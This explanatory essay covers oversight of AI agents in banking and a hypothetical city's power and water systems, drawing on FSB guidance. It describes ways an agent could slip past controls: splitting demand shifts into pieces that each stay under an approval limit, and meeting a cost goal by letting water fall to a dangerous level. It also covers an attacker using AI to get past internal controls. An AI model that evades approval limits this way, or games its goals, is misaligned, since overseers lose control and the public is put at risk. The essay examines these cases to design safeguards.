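The FSB's June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), gives examples of such controls. A firm could require approval for high-risk actions and for any step outside the scope people first gave the agent. It could require one or two people to approve payments above a certain value, or deny the agent access to the payment system so that a person has to make each payment. Performance measures can also trigger a change in oversight, for example from occasional checks to approval of every decision.

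The city isn't a financial firm, but it could use the same method. Suppose its supervisory AI needs approval to move more than 5 megawatts of demand from one hour to another. It could still move 4 megawatts three times, 12 in total, without approval. The city can prevent this by applying the limit to the total moved in an hour. Without a supervisory AI, three separate systems could each move 4 megawatts, and none would have a record of the total. Applying the limit would then require a shared meter on the power line or a person who receives all three systems' plans.

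Under the draft, meaningful approval requires reviewers to have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and the firm should investigate reviewers who approve everything without changes. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer has stopped reading, since a very good agent's proposals would also be approved often. The firm could check by adding 20 deliberately bad proposals to a reviewer's queue and blocking the agent from carrying them out. The reviewer is evidently checking if they reject 19 of these, but not if they reject only four.

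### Why the FSB dropped "synthetic employees"

The June draft advised firms that use more and more agents to adapt their human-resources controls and treat the agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison makes some practical sense, because a bank gives a new employee an identity, limited access and a manager, and the draft recommended individual identifiers, minimum permissions and named supervisors for AI.

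The final version drops the comparison. It instead tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans and may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", CNA reports. The FSB said it had strengthened its advice on agents because of comments on the draft, growing interest among firms and the distinct risks of the technology. The new sentence suggests the objection to "synthetic employees" was that a manager who thinks of an agent as an employee may expect it to understand what an instruction leaves unsaid.

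For example, a water company might tell an employee to cut the electricity bill by a tenth. The employee knows without being told that the company still wants water in the tanks. An agent with the same instruction might let the level fall to the legal minimum every evening, which would save money but could leave too little water to fight a fire.

Agents can also change faster than employees do. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning in the final report that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gets new tools or prompts. A year of good work is therefore weaker evidence about an agent that received a new prompt this morning than about an employee. It would be sensible for firms to retest an agent after such a change, and perhaps return to closer approval for a while.

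Comparing agents to employees could also create confusion about who is responsible. An employee can refuse an improper order and may be fired for obeying it, but an agent can't take the blame in this way, so the people who assigned its work remain answerable. The draft already stated that firms and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring.

### Twenty banks that all follow the guidance

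The FSB has known about risks between firms since at least 2024. Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*, which reproduces the announcement of an FSB report from that year, lists correlated markets and dependence on a few suppliers among the weaknesses that AI could make worse. The final guidance also warns that autonomous agents could disrupt connected systems.

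Its recommendations are still mostly for individual firms. Suppose 20 banks each let an agent sell up to £50 million of a particular bond without approval. That limit may be cautious for each bank, but if all 20 agents sell the full amount on the same morning, they sell £1 billion of a bond when buyers normally take £400 million of it in a day. None of these sales would need approval, because each bank based its limit on its own risk.

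The draft advises firms to test how agents interact with other agents before and after deployment. That would help a bank that has several agents, but its rivals are unlikely to provide theirs for testing. The draft also supports sector-wide exercises and secure sharing of near-misses. These could reveal the combined £1 billion, but no bank would have a duty to lower its limit, because the FSB presents its practices as optional. The authorities need to answer Breeden's question about whether they can contain what firms' models do together.

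The FSB's guidance gives better practical advice than the AI Act about when people should intervene, but it has less force. Neither makes anyone responsible for the whole set of separate systems.

### How common-cause failures change the average

A duty to check each system separately is most useful when the systems fail independently. Suppose a city has 100 separate systems, and each fails on 1% of days. On average, one system fails each day. If the failures are independent, at least one system fails on about 63% of days, but all 100 will practically never fail on the same day.

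A supervisor detects early signs of trouble and halves the daily failure rate to 0.5%. But on 0.1% of days it fails and disables all 100 units. The average number of failures a day is then 0.5 from ordinary failures plus 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 from total stoppages, or about 0.6. That is 40% fewer than before, but everything stops about once in 1,000 days.

Separate units can share a weakness even without a supervisor. If all 100 run on one model, and a fault in that model disables them all on 0.1% of days, the average number out of service on a given day rises from 1 to about 1.1, and all of them stop at once about one day in 1,000. If the supervised units also share such a model, two independent faults can stop them all, one in the supervisor and one in the model.

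| Arrangement | Average failures a day | Total stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate units, independent faults | 1.0 | Practically never |
| Supervisor over independent units | 0.6 | Once in 1,000 days |
| Separate units with a shared model | 1.1 | Once in 1,000 days |
| Supervisor over units with a shared model | 0.7 | Once in 500 days |

The average counts a stoppage of 100 units as 100 times as bad as one failure. It may be much worse, because repair crews can't be everywhere and the hospital's backup supplier may be down too. If a total stoppage does as much harm as *C* single failures, the supervisor's average daily harm is 0.5 + 0.001*C*, compared with 1 for independent units, so the supervisor is worth having only if *C* is below 500. Separate units that share a model have an average daily harm of 1 + 0.001*C*. The supervisor does less harm than they do whatever *C* is, as long as its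 own units don't share that model.

The city would find it hard to learn these numbers from experience. A supervisor with a 0.1% daily chance of total failure has a 37% chance of running for 1,000 days without one. After those nearly three years, its operators might reasonably believe that it had simply halved the failures.

Most of the supervisor's danger in this example arises because the units cannot work without it. If they could return to their old settings whenever it stopped, they would fail at the old rate of one a day on those few days, and the long-run average would be about 0.5 a day. This fallback protects against a supervisor that stops, but one that sends harmful instructions needs a separate check, such as a rule-based gate.

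Separate units can reduce their risk by using two models. If 50 units run on each and the models fail independently, the average stays at 1.1. But a fault usually stops only half the city, about once in 500 days, and both halves stop on the same day once in a million days. Real models may be less independent, since their makers often train them on similar data and run them on the same cloud services.

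### Concentrated power and divided responsibility

Whoever sets the supervisor's priorities has considerable power. In a shortage, a system that directs electricity and water determines which districts go without. A mayor who controlled its goals could protect districts that voted for the ruling party. Like a central bank that relied on BoB, the city could also lose the staff it would need to manage without the system.

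The AI Act gives limited protection against this, because it regulates the safety of AI systems more than the balance of power within a city. Before using most kinds of listed high-risk AI, public bodies must assess how it will affect fundamental rights, but the Act exempts AI used in critical infrastructure. The provider must still consider risks to those rights, but it doesn't employ the mayor and may want to keep the contract.

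The best remedy is to keep the priorities outside the supervisor. The city council can publish the order in which districts lose supply and require a recorded vote to change it. The power and water companies can keep the right to refuse an instruction that would endanger their equipment or customers. The supervisor's authority can also expire every year unless the council renews it. A company could use its right of refusal to protect its own customers in a general emergency, so it should have to give its reasons to an independent body straight away.

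Separate systems spread power more widely, but they also spread responsibility. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to a harm that nobody seems responsible for it. After the taps run dry, the power company can blame the agreement that let it cut power to the pumps, the water company can blame the power cuts, and both can blame their suppliers.

The city needs one body that is responsible for the connections between the systems. More detailed duties for each supplier wouldn't solve this. The body should receive logs from all three systems, with their clocks synchronised, investigate near-misses and be able to order changes to any of the systems. The AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its AI components, but not between companies whose systems only share a power line. So the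 city would have to write these powers and duties into its purchasing contracts and its agreements with the two companies.

Such a body would have some of a supervisor's power. But it would change the rules after an investigation, with time for the companies to object, and wouldn't operate the pumps itself.

### A single target and a shared supplier

A supervisor gives an attacker one place to disrupt every system under it. The FSB's draft describes a 2026 test scenario for British financial firms in which an attacker uses AI to get past a firm's internal controls, create staff accounts and commit theft and fraud through them. An attacker using a false account with access to the city's supervisor could send orders to all three services.

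The draft recommends giving each agent only the permissions it needs, dividing networks into segments, and using several layers of defence so that one breach doesn't defeat them all. For the city, the most useful layer would be fixed limits in the pumps' own controllers, like those in industrial plants. An attacker who took over the supervisor could then waste electricity and disrupt the schedule but couldn't use it to drain a tank.

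Three separate systems look safer only if their suppliers do not share a language model or a cloud company. If they do, an attacker who corrupts a shared update could reach all three without going through a supervisory AI. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that FSB chair Andrew Bailey has asked financial firms and technology companies to prepare for simultaneous disruption across several firms or shared technology.

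The city should therefore ask its suppliers which models and services they depend on, and require that at least one essential service can run without the shared models and services. It can also install each update on five of 100 units first, so that an update that fails at once stops five units instead of 100. This gives much less protection against a fault that appears only in a heatwave, or against malicious code that waits for a particular date.

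Staged updates also conflict with another of the draft's recommendations, to install security fixes promptly because advanced AI can find and exploit weaknesses quickly. A week's trial on five units leaves the other 95 exposed during that time. For an urgent fix, the trial may have to be cut to an hour, with outside access to the remaining units temporarily restricted.

### Operators who can't check the whole and interactions nobody sees

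A supervisory AI brings all the information into one control room, but the people there may not be able to evaluate it. An engineer who understands pumps may not know whether a signal plan is sensible. If the engineer approves the combined plan because the water part looks right, the rest has been approved without anyone judging it.

The city can divide the review by subject, but somebody also has to examine how each service affects the others. It would help to make the supervisor report these effects separately, such as how much electricity the new pump schedule needs and which signals would lose power in a cut. A reviewer could then check a few of these figures against meters and leave the internal details to specialists.

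The FSB's draft also suggests using AI to monitor other AI and alert people to problems. An AI monitor can check far more decisions than people could read. It should have its own sensors and use a different model from the system it watches, just as a central bank should use a different model from the firms it regulates.

Without a supervisory AI, each operator can understand one system fairly well and still miss interactions between systems. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten systems form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the order of events adds more cases. Engineers can start with systems that share a power line, a pipe, a road or a supplier, since those have a clear way to affect one another.

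A joint simulation is the best way to find interactions before they do harm, as long as it runs for long enough. The first cut would pass a test of the power system alone that ended once demand fell below 100 megawatts. The danger appears only when the simulation includes the water system and continues until the pumps restart. To run this test, the two companies wouldn't have to reveal their software. Each could connect a working copy of its system that receives the other's outputs, and the city could choose the weather, demand and faults.
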